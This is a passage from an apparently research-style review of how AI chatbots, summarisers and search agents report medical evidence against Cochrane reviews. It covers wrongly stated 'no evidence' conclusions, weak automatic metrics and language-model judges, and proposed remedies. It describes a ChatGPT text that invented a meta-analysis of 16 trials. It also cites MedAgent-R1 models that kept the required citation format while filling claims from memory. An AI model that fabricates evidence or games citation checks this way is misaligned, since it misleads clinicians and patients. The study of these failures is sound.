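*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reports much better results. Across 888 Cochrane reviews, the AI search found an average of 95.0% of the included studies. In a separate test on 108 reviews, the screening step kept 96.9% of the eligible abstracts. The corresponding figures from Lau and Golder's counts are 53% for the search and 67% for screening.

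The technology has probably improved, but the newer test was also easier. The researchers used the titles of the finished reviews as search queries, and they counted only studies with a digital object identifier, which leaves out many old or unpublished trials. They don't report how many results each search returned, and a long enough list will contain almost every relevant study. Half of the authors work for Elicit and half for Pfizer.

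### Current chatbots and small trials

Most people use a general chatbot rather than a specialist tool. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three general chatbots with web search in July 2026, using questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews. The researchers posed as a patient, a clinician or a researcher, asked for individual studies and told the chatbots not to use existing reviews. They ran each version of a question four times, which produced 720 answers in total.

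| Chatbot | Average share of Cochrane's studies listed | Average number of studies listed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 63.1% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 3.9 |

These results are far better than the median in Clark and colleagues' review, but an average answer still left out about 60% of the studies. Gemini listed about four studies per answer and may have found others that it left out, so some of the omissions may not be search failures. The chatbots listed a slightly smaller share of Cochrane's studies for the "patient" (36.1%) than for the "researcher" (42.8%).

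Together, the answers included 74.2% of Cochrane's studies. Each doubling in a trial's size raised its odds of appearing by 50%. A trial of 400 people is three doublings larger than a trial of 50, so its odds were about 3.4 times as high. If the smaller trial had a 50% chance of appearing, the larger one would have had a 77% chance.

Missing small trials often does little harm when large ones exist, because the large ones dominate a pooled result. But some questions have only small trials, and a chatbot that tends to miss those could report that nobody has studied the treatment. Liu and colleagues did not assess the chatbots' conclusions, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened.

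### What a missed review does to the verdict

In EvidenceAgentBench, the models searched the literature themselves, which makes it possible to compare the wording of their answers with what they found. They could normally find the Cochrane review behind each question, but Gumus also ran a condition in which he hid it, along with all other Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review's search date. A language model then labelled answers whose wording was stronger or weaker than the certainty of the evidence allowed. His counts give these rates:

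| Access to the Cochrane review | Answers | Worded too strongly | Worded too weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available and read | 639 | 18% | 1% |
| Available but not read | 130 | 33% | 16% |
| Hidden | 117 | 38% | 21% |

Both errors were more common when the model had not read the review. Excessive doubt, which includes mild understatement, increased far more than the other error but was still less common. The first two rows could differ partly because reviews on difficult questions are harder to find. However, answers based on the review also had higher overall scores when Gumus compared answers to the same question.

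In one case, a model found a 2020 Cochrane review whose database entry mentioned that newer reviews now covered the question. The model did not look for them and answered that the certainty of the evidence was low. The current review had found high-certainty evidence of no difference. The answer matched the review the model had read but was out of date, and a reader might wait for trials that researchers had already done.

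When Gumus hid the reviews, many of the poor answers also accurately described the evidence the models had. He had an AI assistant examine a sample, and it found 11 answers that gave a lower certainty than the review. All 11 described the available evidence correctly. The models lacked the reviewers' own rating, which a model can't always reconstruct from individual trials.

Models that failed to find the evidence sometimes gave no answer instead of claiming there was none. This happened in 43 of 160 attempts with the reviews hidden. The models typically kept rewording their searches, seldom opened the results, and reached the message limit. A commercial product can hardly show its users nothing, so its developer has to decide what it should answer when the model reaches that limit.

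### Reviews written from memory

A model can also write a review without searching for studies. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, Yun, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave three models the titles of recent Cochrane reviews and asked for evidence summaries. The models were ChatGPT and two trained on scientific text, Galactica and BioMedLM. They had no sources, so they relied entirely on their training.

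One ChatGPT text covered stem cells for brain damage in preterm babies, the question for which Cochrane had found no eligible studies. It described a search up to March 2021, which nobody had run, and a meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials with 1,153 babies. It concluded that the treatment is safe and has no significant effect on the brain damage, but may improve long-term development. It ended with a call for more high-quality trials.

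The two reviews had different criteria, so they would normally differ somewhat in the number of studies they included. But Cochrane's reviewers were willing to accept even trials with imperfect randomisation, and they are very unlikely to have missed 16 randomised ones. The correct answer was a no-evidence statement, and ChatGPT replaced it with a no-effect statement and a false assurance of safety. Even if the invented numbers were real, they wouldn't show "no effect", because the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio for the brain damage runs from 0.78 to 1.09, which includes a 22% reduction. A reader could safely accept little of the conclusion except the call for more trials.

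Yun and colleagues then interviewed 16 experts on systematic reviews. Each saw two of six preselected texts and one on a topic they had worked on. All of them found at least some of the texts hard to tell from real reviews at first glance. Eight thought the summaries were too general. An epidemiologist said of one summary that "none of those statements probably are wrong", but that it didn't say much either. A checker who looks only for false statements may find none in a generic summary.

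The experts also worried about firm conclusions without evidence. One professor read a generated review on a topic they had reviewed themselves and said "it found evidence that we did not find". Others objected that they couldn't tell which studies, if any, supported a statement. Yun and colleagues had chosen the six texts to illustrate different problems, so the interviews can't show how common each problem was.

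The models in that study are very old, and many chatbots now search the web. Models that answer from memory can also make the opposite error, as GPT-5 did when it wrongly answered "no evidence" in Wang and Chen's test.

### Tools in public use

Jung and colleagues tested services that people already use for health questions, including Google's AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results, and OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors. The answers were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the Cochrane review, even though the services could have found it online. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.361 to 0.522. F1 combines precision (roughly, the share of an answer's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions) and recall (the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers).

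A score in this range can result from omissions even when little of what the services wrote was false. An answer with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45, mainly because it leaves out most of the conclusions. F1 doesn't distinguish between omitted benefits, harms and warnings about weak evidence.

In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, librarians and other information specialists similarly compared 225 chatbot answers with evidence summaries they had written themselves for 45 questions. Of the answers, 47 matched fully, 177 matched partly and only one did not match at all. An answer that denied there were studies when a specialist had found some should usually have counted as no match, so outright denials were probably rare. But a language model had written the questions, which may have favoured familiar topics, and an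 answer could match partly and still contain a good deal of misplaced doubt.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the service supported its answers with evidence and avoided invented citations. It did best on questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. *AI Research Assistants and Cochrane Reviews* (2025) describes a study closer to what is needed, with a plan to compare five tools with Cochrane reviews of exercise and classify the tools' conclusions as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear. The study was under way in June 2025 and had no results at that point.

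None of these evaluations reports how often a service says evidence is absent or uncertain, or how often that is correct. Gumus's figures come closest, but only one of his questions lacked evidence, so they show almost nothing about whether a tool detects a real gap in the research.

Even a careful count would apply only to a particular product at a particular time. Cochrane has announced that its publishing partner, Wiley, will license the full collection of Cochrane reviews to OpenEvidence, so tests done before that change may not describe the service afterwards. Answers also vary without any announced change. When Liu and colleagues repeated the same question to Gemini, an average of 56% of the Cochrane studies that appeared in either of two answers appeared in both. For ChatGPT, the average was 80%.

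The searches are mostly hidden. Liu and colleagues could see which studies a chatbot listed but not what it had searched for or rejected, and Lau and Golder could not reproduce how Elicit chose its 500 records. If a chatbot's answer is that no trials exist, a doctor who knows of one can prove the answer false but cannot tell what caused the error. The doctor can investigate by giving the chatbot the missing trial and asking again. If the answer changes, the chatbot had probably missed the trial or rejected it too early. If the answer is still that no trials exist, the fault is more likely in how the model interprets or summarises what it has.

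## Can software detect these statements?

Expert checking is slow and expensive. Wallace and colleagues spent nearly $2,000 on ratings for their five systems, and the doctors who worked with Jung and colleagues took an average of six minutes per fact. Developers who want to compare many versions of a model therefore rely on automatic metrics. A summary with an unsupported no-evidence statement can score well on any of the common ones, though the reasons differ by metric.

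### Shared words

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how much wording a generated summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual version of each score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of words (or pairs, for ROUGE-2) in the two texts.

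In an invented example, the reference summary is "Zinc lozenges probably shorten colds in adults, but more trials are needed to find the best dose." A stock summary of the same review might be "There is insufficient evidence to support the use of zinc lozenges for colds in adults. More trials are needed." The summaries have 17 and 19 words, of which 11 match, so ROUGE-1 is 22/36, or 61%. The table compares the stock summary with a correct one in different words, "Adults who take zinc probably get over colds sooner."

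| Score | Stock summary (wrong) | Reworded summary (right) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 61% | 31% |
| ROUGE-2 | 35% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 50% | 23% |

The wrong summary scores at least about twice as high as the correct one. Its matches come from the topic, the call for trials and small words such as "to" and "the". The words that state the conclusion make up only a small part of either text.

BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context instead of counting exact matches, so the reworded summary would get some credit for "get over colds sooner". But it averages over all the words, most of which concern the topic.

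Wang and colleagues tested such scores on the roughly 600 Cochrane summaries their annotators had rated. The table gives the correlation between each automatic score and the annotators' ratings of how well the summaries agreed with the reviewers' conclusions. A useful score would have a correlation well above zero, or well below zero for Delta-EI, where lower scores are better.

| Automatic score | Direction | Strength of claim |
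|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.007 | −0.035 |
| BERTScore | 0.036 | −0.033 |
| Delta-EI | −0.060 | −0.054 |
| Similarity of whole texts (three versions) | −0.017 to 0.001 | −0.093 to −0.056 |
| Overlap in population, intervention and outcome | 0.033 | 0.050 |

Only one of these, −0.093, was statistically significant, but it has the wrong sign and could easily be due to chance among so many comparisons. The overlap score did correlate with rated agreement on population, intervention and outcome (0.358), so it can help show whether a summary is on the right subject. Disagreement among the annotators may partly explain the failure on strength, but not on direction, where they agreed well.

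The automatic scores also ranked the six systems differently from the annotators, whose rankings for direction and strength were identical:

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Delta-EI | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

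ITTC-2 ranked first on both ROUGE and Delta-EI, but the annotators ranked it last. It used one stock phrase in about two thirds of its summaries. Repetition doesn't guarantee a high score, since the BART baseline was nearly as repetitive and came last on all three measures. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' rankings is −0.26, but with only six systems, this is indistinguishable from zero.

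The automatic rankings are also unstable. On the public leaderboard, which used the whole test set and slightly different calculations, SciSpace ranked last on BERTScore instead of first, and the BART baseline ranked first on Delta-EI instead of last.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar result with ROUGE-L. Their five systems scored nearly the same, between 0.263 and 0.268, on the reviews from which the hired doctor's sample was taken, but the doctor judged some systems clearly more accurate than others. Across all the rated summaries, those with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to have slightly better factual ratings, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18).

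Hsu and colleagues got a better result, with correlations of 0.59 for ROUGE and 0.56 for BERTScore against experts' ratings of factuality. Both the metrics and the experts compared each summary with the source studies instead of the reviewers' conclusion. This comparison favours summaries that repeat the studies' claims. It might penalise a stock "no evidence" statement because trial abstracts seldom use that wording, but it would penalise the statement equally if it were correct.

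### Comparing the reported findings

Wallace and colleagues also designed a score, findings-JSD, that compares the results in the reference and generated summaries and ignores most of the wording. For each summary, one model picks out the sentence that seems to state the main finding, and a second estimates the probability that this sentence reports a significant difference. The score measures how far apart the two estimates are.

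The measure of distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the probabilities of a significant difference are $p$ for the reference and $q$ for the generated summary, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is the entropy from the test in which DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the trials. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if the model is certain of opposite answers. These invented examples show what it detects:

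| Reference summary | Generated summary | $p$ | $q$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc shortens colds | There is insufficient evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Large trials show that zinc makes no difference | There is insufficient evidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Zinc reduces nausea | Zinc increases nausea | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The score can detect a no-evidence statement that replaces a clear benefit. It misses one that replaces a clear finding of no effect, because the statement and the finding both usually count as "no significant difference", as they did in DeYoung and colleagues' test. The last row counts as a match because Wallace and colleagues merged significant increases and significant decreases into one category.

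In practice, even the first kind of error was hard to detect. Findings-JSD correlated with the doctor's ratings of factual agreement but explained only 5% of their variation (R² = 0.05). A divergence 0.5 higher went with a rating about 0.65 points lower on the five-point scale. Findings-JSD also didn't distinguish the system with marked-up inputs from its baseline (p = 0.40), although the doctor's ratings did (p ≈ 0.001). The model was trained on reports of single trials, which may be why it performed poorly on reviewers' more qualified conclusions.

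Delta-EI is a later version that makes the comparison for each pair of treatment and outcome and adds up the divergences. Wang and colleagues found that its scores tended to be slightly better when the directions agreed, but the difference was too small to be useful for judging a single summary. Delta-EI relies on the same kind of training data, whose labels are significant increase, significant decrease and no significant difference. Adding a label for inconclusive or missing evidence would address the problem in the second row. Wang and colleagues' annotators already used such a label, recording "no effect" under direction and "not enough evidence" under strength.

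### Not contradicted, but not supported

The scores described so far mostly measure agreement with the reviewers. Entailment models can test directly whether the source studies support a summary. Such a model takes two texts and estimates the probability of each of three relations: the first text supports the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To check a summary, a program pairs the source with each sentence of the summary.

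Suppose an abstract reports that colds were two days shorter with zinc than with placebo. It supports "Zinc shortened colds" and contradicts "Zinc did not affect the length of colds". It neither supports nor contradicts "There is insufficient evidence on the long-term safety of zinc", because it doesn't mention long-term safety. A program that flags only contradictions will not flag this last statement.

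A program that checks whether the source text entails each statement should flag an unsupported "no evidence" statement. But if it checks one abstract at a time, it will also flag a summary that fairly calls the results of several conflicting trials inconclusive, because no single abstract supports that conclusion.

Williams compared an entailment model's scores with his hand ratings of 51 pairs. The average entailment score had a modest correlation with the overall rating (r = 0.304, p = 0.030). It had essentially no correlation with the rating for unsupported claims, the most serious problem in the sample (r = −0.058, p = 0.686). Because the sample is small, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, but even the ends of that range are too weak to make the score a reliable check.

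According to Williams, a plausible invented claim can get a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. This explains why contradiction scores would miss it, but a good entailment model should label such a claim neutral. It may matter more that he averaged the scores of all the sentences in a summary. The averages were only 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.251 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even most ordinary sentences scored low. If seven sentences score 0.20 and an unsupported eighth scores 0.05, the average is 0.18, which is well within the normal variation between summaries.

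One of Williams's other results also casts doubt on the contradiction scores. Their strongest correlation was a positive one with the rating for selective reporting. Higher ratings meant more balanced reporting, so summaries with more apparent contradictions were rated as more balanced, unless Williams reversed one of the scales. He takes this as a sign that contradiction scores can detect one-sided reporting, but that would require a negative correlation.

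More elaborate entailment checks have not done much better. Hsu and colleagues tried two that split a summary into small factual units and check whether the source supports each one. Scores from both correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings of factuality.

*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic checks with two senior medical students' ratings of 345 plain-language summaries, each covering a single trial. For the accuracy of the reported findings, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.405 with the students' ratings. The best of the older methods, which generates questions and compares the answers from the summary and the source, reached about 0.25. A check that tests whether the source entails each small grammatical unit of the summary reached 0.075, and three smaller language models scored below 0.06.

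The checks were better at comparing whole systems than at judging single summaries. Joseph and colleagues left out statements that a model had added to the abstract's content, because checking them requires outside knowledge. Unsupported no-evidence statements are usually additions of this kind.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model to rate summaries. The model can process all the trials at once and, in principle, check whether a conclusion of "insufficient evidence" follows from them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between these models and experts in many settings, but the agreement varied widely across tasks, instructions and models.

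Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questions as their experts. Its agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.50 for coverage of the studies' claims, 0.35 for factuality and 0.04 for coherence. GPT-4's average factuality scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the experts' for every set of summaries. Even the factuality kappa of 0.35 is doubtful, because GPT-4's published averages for factuality and coverage are identical in every row. Either GPT-4 did not distinguish between the two questions or someone copied the wrong column.

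Jung and colleagues had more success with a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a narrower question. The model judged whether a Cochrane review supported a single fact, contradicted it or did neither. Its average kappa with the two doctors was 0.512, and the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.519. The model also judged whether a generated conclusion covered a fact from the review, where its average kappa with the doctors was 0.695 and theirs with each other was 0.658. The tests used only 129 and 119 facts, but they suggest that the model agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor would.

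The three labels distinguish contradicted statements from unsupported ones, and the scoring penalizes contradictions more. If the review supports three of a conclusion's four facts and neither supports nor contradicts the fourth, the conclusion's precision is 0.75. If the review contradicts the fourth, precision falls to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

But the judge compares the facts with the review, not with the source studies. So it would accept the "insufficient evidence" verdict in the asthma example, which matched the reviewers' conclusion but had no basis in the abstracts. Some stock sentences may never reach the judge, because an earlier step removes "generic responses" and other material that doesn't help answer the question. The step that splits text into facts can also change the strength of a claim. The doctors rated 96.4% of the extracted facts as faithful, but in one case the step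 dropped the qualification that only "some studies" had found a benefit.

A judge's occasional errors add up when a conclusion contains many facts. Jung and colleagues report that 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. If a judge wrongly labelled 3% of facts as contradicted, a conclusion with 20 correct facts would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The true error rate may be lower, but the reported percentages are less certain than the agreement on single facts suggests.

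Using several language models as judges can help. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models decided whether clinical summaries contained certain key facts. Its agreement (kappa) with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81 for one summarising system and 0.75 for another, compared with 0.67 for a single physician on the first system. But the jury only checked for facts that should be present, so it would not penalise a summary that contained all of them and added an unsupported "insufficient evidence" statement.

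A jury also can't correct errors that its members share. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had two large models compare literature reviews. The models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they often disagreed with experts. The paper suggests that both models favoured fluent, well-formatted text and paid too little attention to whether the cited studies supported the claims. Models with that bias could miss stock conclusions, which are nearly always fluent.

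Smaller language models can miss most errors when used as judges. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on summaries of patients' health records. Each model found only two of the nine hallucinations that experts identified. Nine hallucinations is a small sample, and the summaries were not of trials, but hospitals that can't send patient data to outside companies may have to use models of this size.

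A judge may also rely on knowledge from its training instead of the supplied evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) included a general fact-checking test in which the relevant evidence for 300 claims was replaced with material meant for other claims. The right response was to give no verdict, but a model with 9 billion parameters gave one for 43 claims, and a model with 27 billion did so for 21. Of the larger model's 21 verdicts, 17 were correct, which suggests that it had used knowledge from its training. Similarly, a judge whose training data included a Cochrane verdict of "insufficient evidence" might accept that statement in a summary even if the supplied abstracts don't support it.

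Strict instructions may reduce this risk. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model checks each sentence of a clinical answer against the guideline passage that the answer quotes. The model is told to treat the quotation as the only source of support and, if unsure between two verdicts, to choose the less favourable one. This works for a no-evidence statement if the guideline says that evidence is lacking. But if the statement is a fair judgement about ten conflicting trials, no single quotation will support it, and a model following these instructions will reject it along with the unsupported statements.

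None of these studies reports how often a judge catches a false no-evidence statement. The 167 findings that Otmakhova and colleagues changed to or from "no evidence" would make a convenient test. A researcher could give a judge the supporting sentences with either the true or the altered finding and count how often it accepts each version.

### Counting repeated phrases

The simplest check is to count repeated phrases across a system's summaries of many reviews. It needs no model or reference summaries. Wang and colleagues used it to find the stock phrases that ROUGE and BERTScore had not penalised.

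A high count shows that a system relies on a phrase, but not whether any particular use of it is wrong. Suppose a system writes "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" in 60 of 100 summaries, and the reviewers reached that verdict in 40 of the same 100 reviews. At least 20 of those 60 statements must disagree with the reviewers, and all 60 could if the system used the phrase only for the other 60 reviews. The count doesn't show which statements disagree, or how many of the 60 the source studies support.

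The check also depends on exact wording. A chatbot might write "the data remain limited" in one answer and "firm conclusions are not yet possible" in the next, and the check would count them separately. A developer would then have to group sentences by meaning before counting them, which again requires a model that can distinguish "no evidence" from "no effect".

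## Trials of remedies

Software can't yet reliably recognise unsupported "no evidence" statements, so developers can't just filter them out. Researchers have instead tried to improve the model's input, make the summaries easier to check, or choose between several drafts. Most experiments measured general accuracy and did not count "no evidence" statements before and after, so a remedy that raised the average score may not have made these statements less common.

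### Better inputs

Wallace and colleagues designed two remedies for trial results that get lost in a long or truncated input. In one, software marked the populations, treatments and outcomes in each abstract, and the sentence that seemed to state the main finding. In the other, software estimated each trial's size and the probability that it was well conducted, multiplied the two, and added trials to the model's limited input in order of score, highest first. A trial of 400 people with a 50% probability scores 200, so it goes in before a trial of 150 people with a 90% probability, which scores 135.

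The hired doctor's mean rating for factual agreement rose from 2.92 out of 5 to 3.46 with markers and to 3.33 with sorting, and both gains were statistically significant. Combining the methods didn't help further, as 47 of 100 summaries scored at least 4, compared with 54 for markers alone. Marshall, who rated 20 reviews, also gave higher ratings with markers (3.70 against 3.35), but with so few reviews the difference could be due to chance.

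Two results cast some doubt on whether markers prevent false "no evidence" statements in particular. TrialsSummarizer ranks trials by size and quality and gives its model marked passages, including the main findings, but it still produced the unsupported claim about oseltamivir and the contradictory summary on ivermectin. When trained on all the reviews, Otmakhova and colleagues' version of PRIMERA with marked medical terms produced more "no evidence" statements than the version without markers, though the sample was small.

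Williams tried adding abstracts of related papers to the prompt. For each of the 200 trials in his study, a program searched 13,746 abstracts linked to registered trials and added the ten most relevant. The models then rewrote all 1,800 summaries. The average entailment score, which estimates how strongly the trial record supports each sentence, rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of sentences that the software judged to be supported rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about one sentence in 77.

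With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even such a small gain is statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show that retrieval reduces unsupported claims, because Williams did not repeat his hand ratings, and the entailment score had not correlated with his ratings for those claims. The prompt also barred the models from including anything from the added abstracts that was missing from the trial record. This limits what the abstracts can contribute, though without the restriction they could have introduced new unsupported claims.

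Hsu and colleagues addressed the difficulty of combining many studies. They started with one-sentence claims from about 25 studies per review, which either a language model or experts had sorted under headings. The summarising model usually received the whole sorted list at once. In a group-by-group version, it summarised the claims under each heading and then combined those summaries. The published factuality ratings allow a comparison with an unsorted list only for Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three models tested:

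| Input to Mistral-7B | Factuality (out of 5) | Coverage of the studies (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 3.18 | 3.86 |
| Headings from a language model | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Headings from experts | 3.27 | 3.81 |
| Headings from experts, group by group | 2.70 | 3.51 |

The standard errors for factuality are between 0.17 and 0.28, so the differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a useful gain. Experts still tended to prefer Mistral's summaries when the input had headings. In comparisons with randomly chosen competitors, the group-by-group version won 58% of the time and the unsorted version 36%. A remedy that makes summaries more appealing but no more accurate could do harm, because readers may trust them more. For GPT-4 and Claude 3, headings made no significant difference to the experts' overall preference.

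### Tracing words to the trials

Ramprasad and colleagues tried to make errors easier to find. TrialsSummarizer passes the five highest-ranked trials to either a standard model or a structured one. The structured model has four decoders, the components that generate text, for populations, interventions, outcomes and main findings. Each decoder receives only the passages of its own kind. For every word $w$, the model combines their probabilities:

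$$p(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} z_k\,p_k(w)$$

Here $p_k(w)$ is the probability that decoder $k$ gives to the word, and $z_k$ is that decoder's weight. The four weights add up to 1. Suppose the findings decoder has a weight of 0.8 and gives "effective" a probability of 0.5, while each of the others gives it 0.05. The word's total probability is 0.41, of which 0.40 comes from the findings decoder. The interface therefore links the word to the findings, and a user who clicks on the word sees the passages that most influenced it. With the standard model, the user has to search all the passages.

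A link shows which passage influenced a word, but that passage may not support the statement. All four decoders were trained on Cochrane conclusions, so the findings decoder could generate "insufficient evidence" as a stock phrase even when the findings are stated without doubt. A user who read the linked passages would notice the mismatch, but one who saw only the link might take it as a sign of support.

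The structured model also offers templates for correcting the overall conclusion. The user chooses a sentence with a fixed verdict, either a significant effect or no effect, and the model fills in the blanks from the relevant decoders. When Marshall asked about chloroquine for COVID-19, the model wrote that the drug was effective. He checked the trials' main findings, saw that this was wrong, and generated a new summary with the template for the correct verdict. In another case, the model reported the effect of semaglutide on weight correctly but treated weight loss as undesirable, and a template corrected that error too.

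A template prevents a generic conclusion because the model no longer chooses the conclusion. But the user then has to determine whether the treatment works, which the summary was supposed to explain. The prototype also has no template for inconclusive evidence. If the chloroquine trials had been too small to show whether the drug worked, both templates would have been wrong.

The structured model was about as accurate as the standard one. On an automatic test of whether generated and published conclusions agreed about a significant result, it scored 52.7 and the standard model 51.8. Its main benefit would have to come from making summaries easier or faster to check. Ramprasad and colleagues illustrated this with examples but did not test it with users. They say a user trial is needed, but judging the summaries takes expertise and a lot of time. A trial could give doctors summaries with known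 errors, with or without the tracing tool, and record how many errors they found, how many correct statements they rejected and how long they took.

Requiring a citation for every claim is also meant to make checking easier, but a model can learn to follow the format while filling in claims from memory. This happened in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), where models answered medical questions with numbered citations. When training rewarded only the final answer, 31.8% of claims had no citation or one that did not support them. For two models with standard retrieval, the rates were 18.8% and 20.5%. *MedCite* (2025), which proposes a method for adding citations to medical answers, still calls for people to check them.

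It is harder to require citations for a no-evidence statement because there may be no passage to cite. A system could instead list the databases, search terms and date of its search, the trials it found, and what each trial reported on the outcome in question. This is only a proposal, but it would give readers something to check.

### Several drafts, or no summary

DeYoung and colleagues tried to fix the failure to combine conflicting results. Their method generates five drafts using diverse beam search, which penalises drafts for resembling one another. The penalty may also reduce stock phrases, since ordinary beam search can produce five versions of the same sentence. RobotReviewer labels each trial as reporting a significant effect or not, and the majority label becomes the expected verdict. The system then chooses the most probable draft with that verdict. If no draft has it, the system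 gives no summary.

The table shows F1 for the ordinary summaries and the chosen drafts. For GPT-4, the researchers sampled five responses instead of using diverse beam search.

| Model | F1, ordinary summary | F1, chosen draft | Reviews with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 0.490 | 0.625 | 36% |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 0.617 | 28% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.633 | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 45% |

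The gains look substantial for the fine-tuned models, but some of the improvement may come from skipping difficult reviews, because F1 for the chosen drafts excludes reviews with no summary. GPT-4's accuracy was 64% with or without the method. Without it, GPT-4 would get 64 out of 100 reviews right and 36 wrong. With it, GPT-4 would give no summary for 45, get about 35 right and get 20 wrong. It would avoid 16 wrong verdicts but lose 29 correct ones.

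Even when DeYoung and colleagues used the true meta-analysis result as the expected verdict, for 41% of reviews none of GPT-4's five drafts matched it. The drafts evidently tended to reach the same verdict, which left little to choose from.

The majority vote is another weakness. Most of the trials of clot-dissolving drugs in Altman and Bland's example were not individually significant, so the system would reject a correct draft about them and prefer one that reported no effect. A draft with the stock phrase "insufficient evidence" would probably pass too, because RobotReviewer has only two categories. DeYoung and colleagues themselves note that the results for medical reviews were biased towards "no effect".

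All the medical results rely on RobotReviewer's labels. People checked the method only on film reviews. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the method had chosen. When judging how well each summary matched the overall opinion of the film, they preferred the method's choice significantly more often.

### How to word an abstention

An abstention means that the system has no acceptable summary to show, which is different from finding that the research is insufficient. Suppose eight good trials all show that a drug works, but all five drafts say that the evidence is insufficient. DeYoung and colleagues' system would rightly reject the drafts. If the product then displayed "There is insufficient evidence" because it had no summary to show, it would repeat the error that the system had rejected.

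A clearer message would be "This tool could not produce a reliable summary of these eight trials. This does not mean that evidence is lacking." The product could then list the trials so the reader still gets something useful. It could do the same when a model reaches its message limit without answering, as sometimes happened in Gumus's test.

Missing studies, inconclusive results and evidence of no effect also need different wording. Bâra and Oprea (2026) partly address this need in *Too much evidence, too little time* with SCEPTER, a system that searches PubMed for papers relevant to a patient's case and writes a summary with separate sections for consistent findings, contested evidence, evidence gaps and overall quality. The prompt requires the summary to give a source for every factual claim and to state when there is little evidence.

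These sections don't solve the problem by themselves. An "evidence gap" in SCEPTER is a gap in the papers it retrieved, and a poor search may be the cause. Its rule for contested evidence also treats "increases" and "no effect" as contradictory. If SCEPTER labelled the non-significant donepezil trial "no effect", it could report a conflict even though the pooled result showed a benefit. Bâra and Oprea tested the system on 150 cases, in which it reduced an average of 576 papers to seven main claims. This result measures how much SCEPTER condensed the literature, but not whether the gaps and conflicts were real.

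A stricter design would store each possibility in a separate field and choose the sentence from the field's value. The following version is a proposal, with invented examples:

| What the system has established | What it could write |
|---|---|
| The search returned no eligible trials | "Our PubMed search found no eligible trials. Other trials may exist." |
| Trials exist, but their abstracts omit the outcome | "We found four trials. Their abstracts do not mention side effects." |
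| The confidence interval includes both a worthwhile effect and none | "Three trials leave it unclear whether the drug reduces pain." |
| The confidence interval excludes any meaningful difference | "The drug makes little or no difference to pain." |
| No draft passed the system's checks | "This tool could not produce a reliable summary." |

A program could use Cumpston and colleagues' rule for "no effect" to choose between the third and fourth rows. In Santesso and colleagues' quality-of-life example, the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a real harm, so the program would choose the "unclear" sentence. It would also need a rating of certainty, because a narrow interval from badly run trials can be misleading.

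The design needs the right numbers, and Polzak and colleagues found that abstracts often omit them. It also can't correct a bad search. An early version of Williams's retrieval system, which matched drug names against a database, found two papers on the cancer drug trastuzumab and none on pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, although all three are widely studied.

### Removing stock phrases from the training text

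Developers could also remove stock phrases from the conclusions used for training. In the closest experiment, which used edited news articles, Choubey and colleagues found that a moderate limit on repeated phrases worked better than a strict one.

For Cochrane reviews, deleting sentences such as "More research is needed" would probably do little harm, because they give readers almost no information. Deleting verdicts of insufficient evidence is riskier. In the earlier example of 100 reviews, every abstract reports a clear benefit, but the reviewers found serious flaws in 40 of them and wrote "insufficient evidence". If a developer removed those 40 reviews from the training set, the model would learn to report a benefit every time. The abstracts would support its statements, but it would contradict the reviewers on about 40% of similar new reviews.

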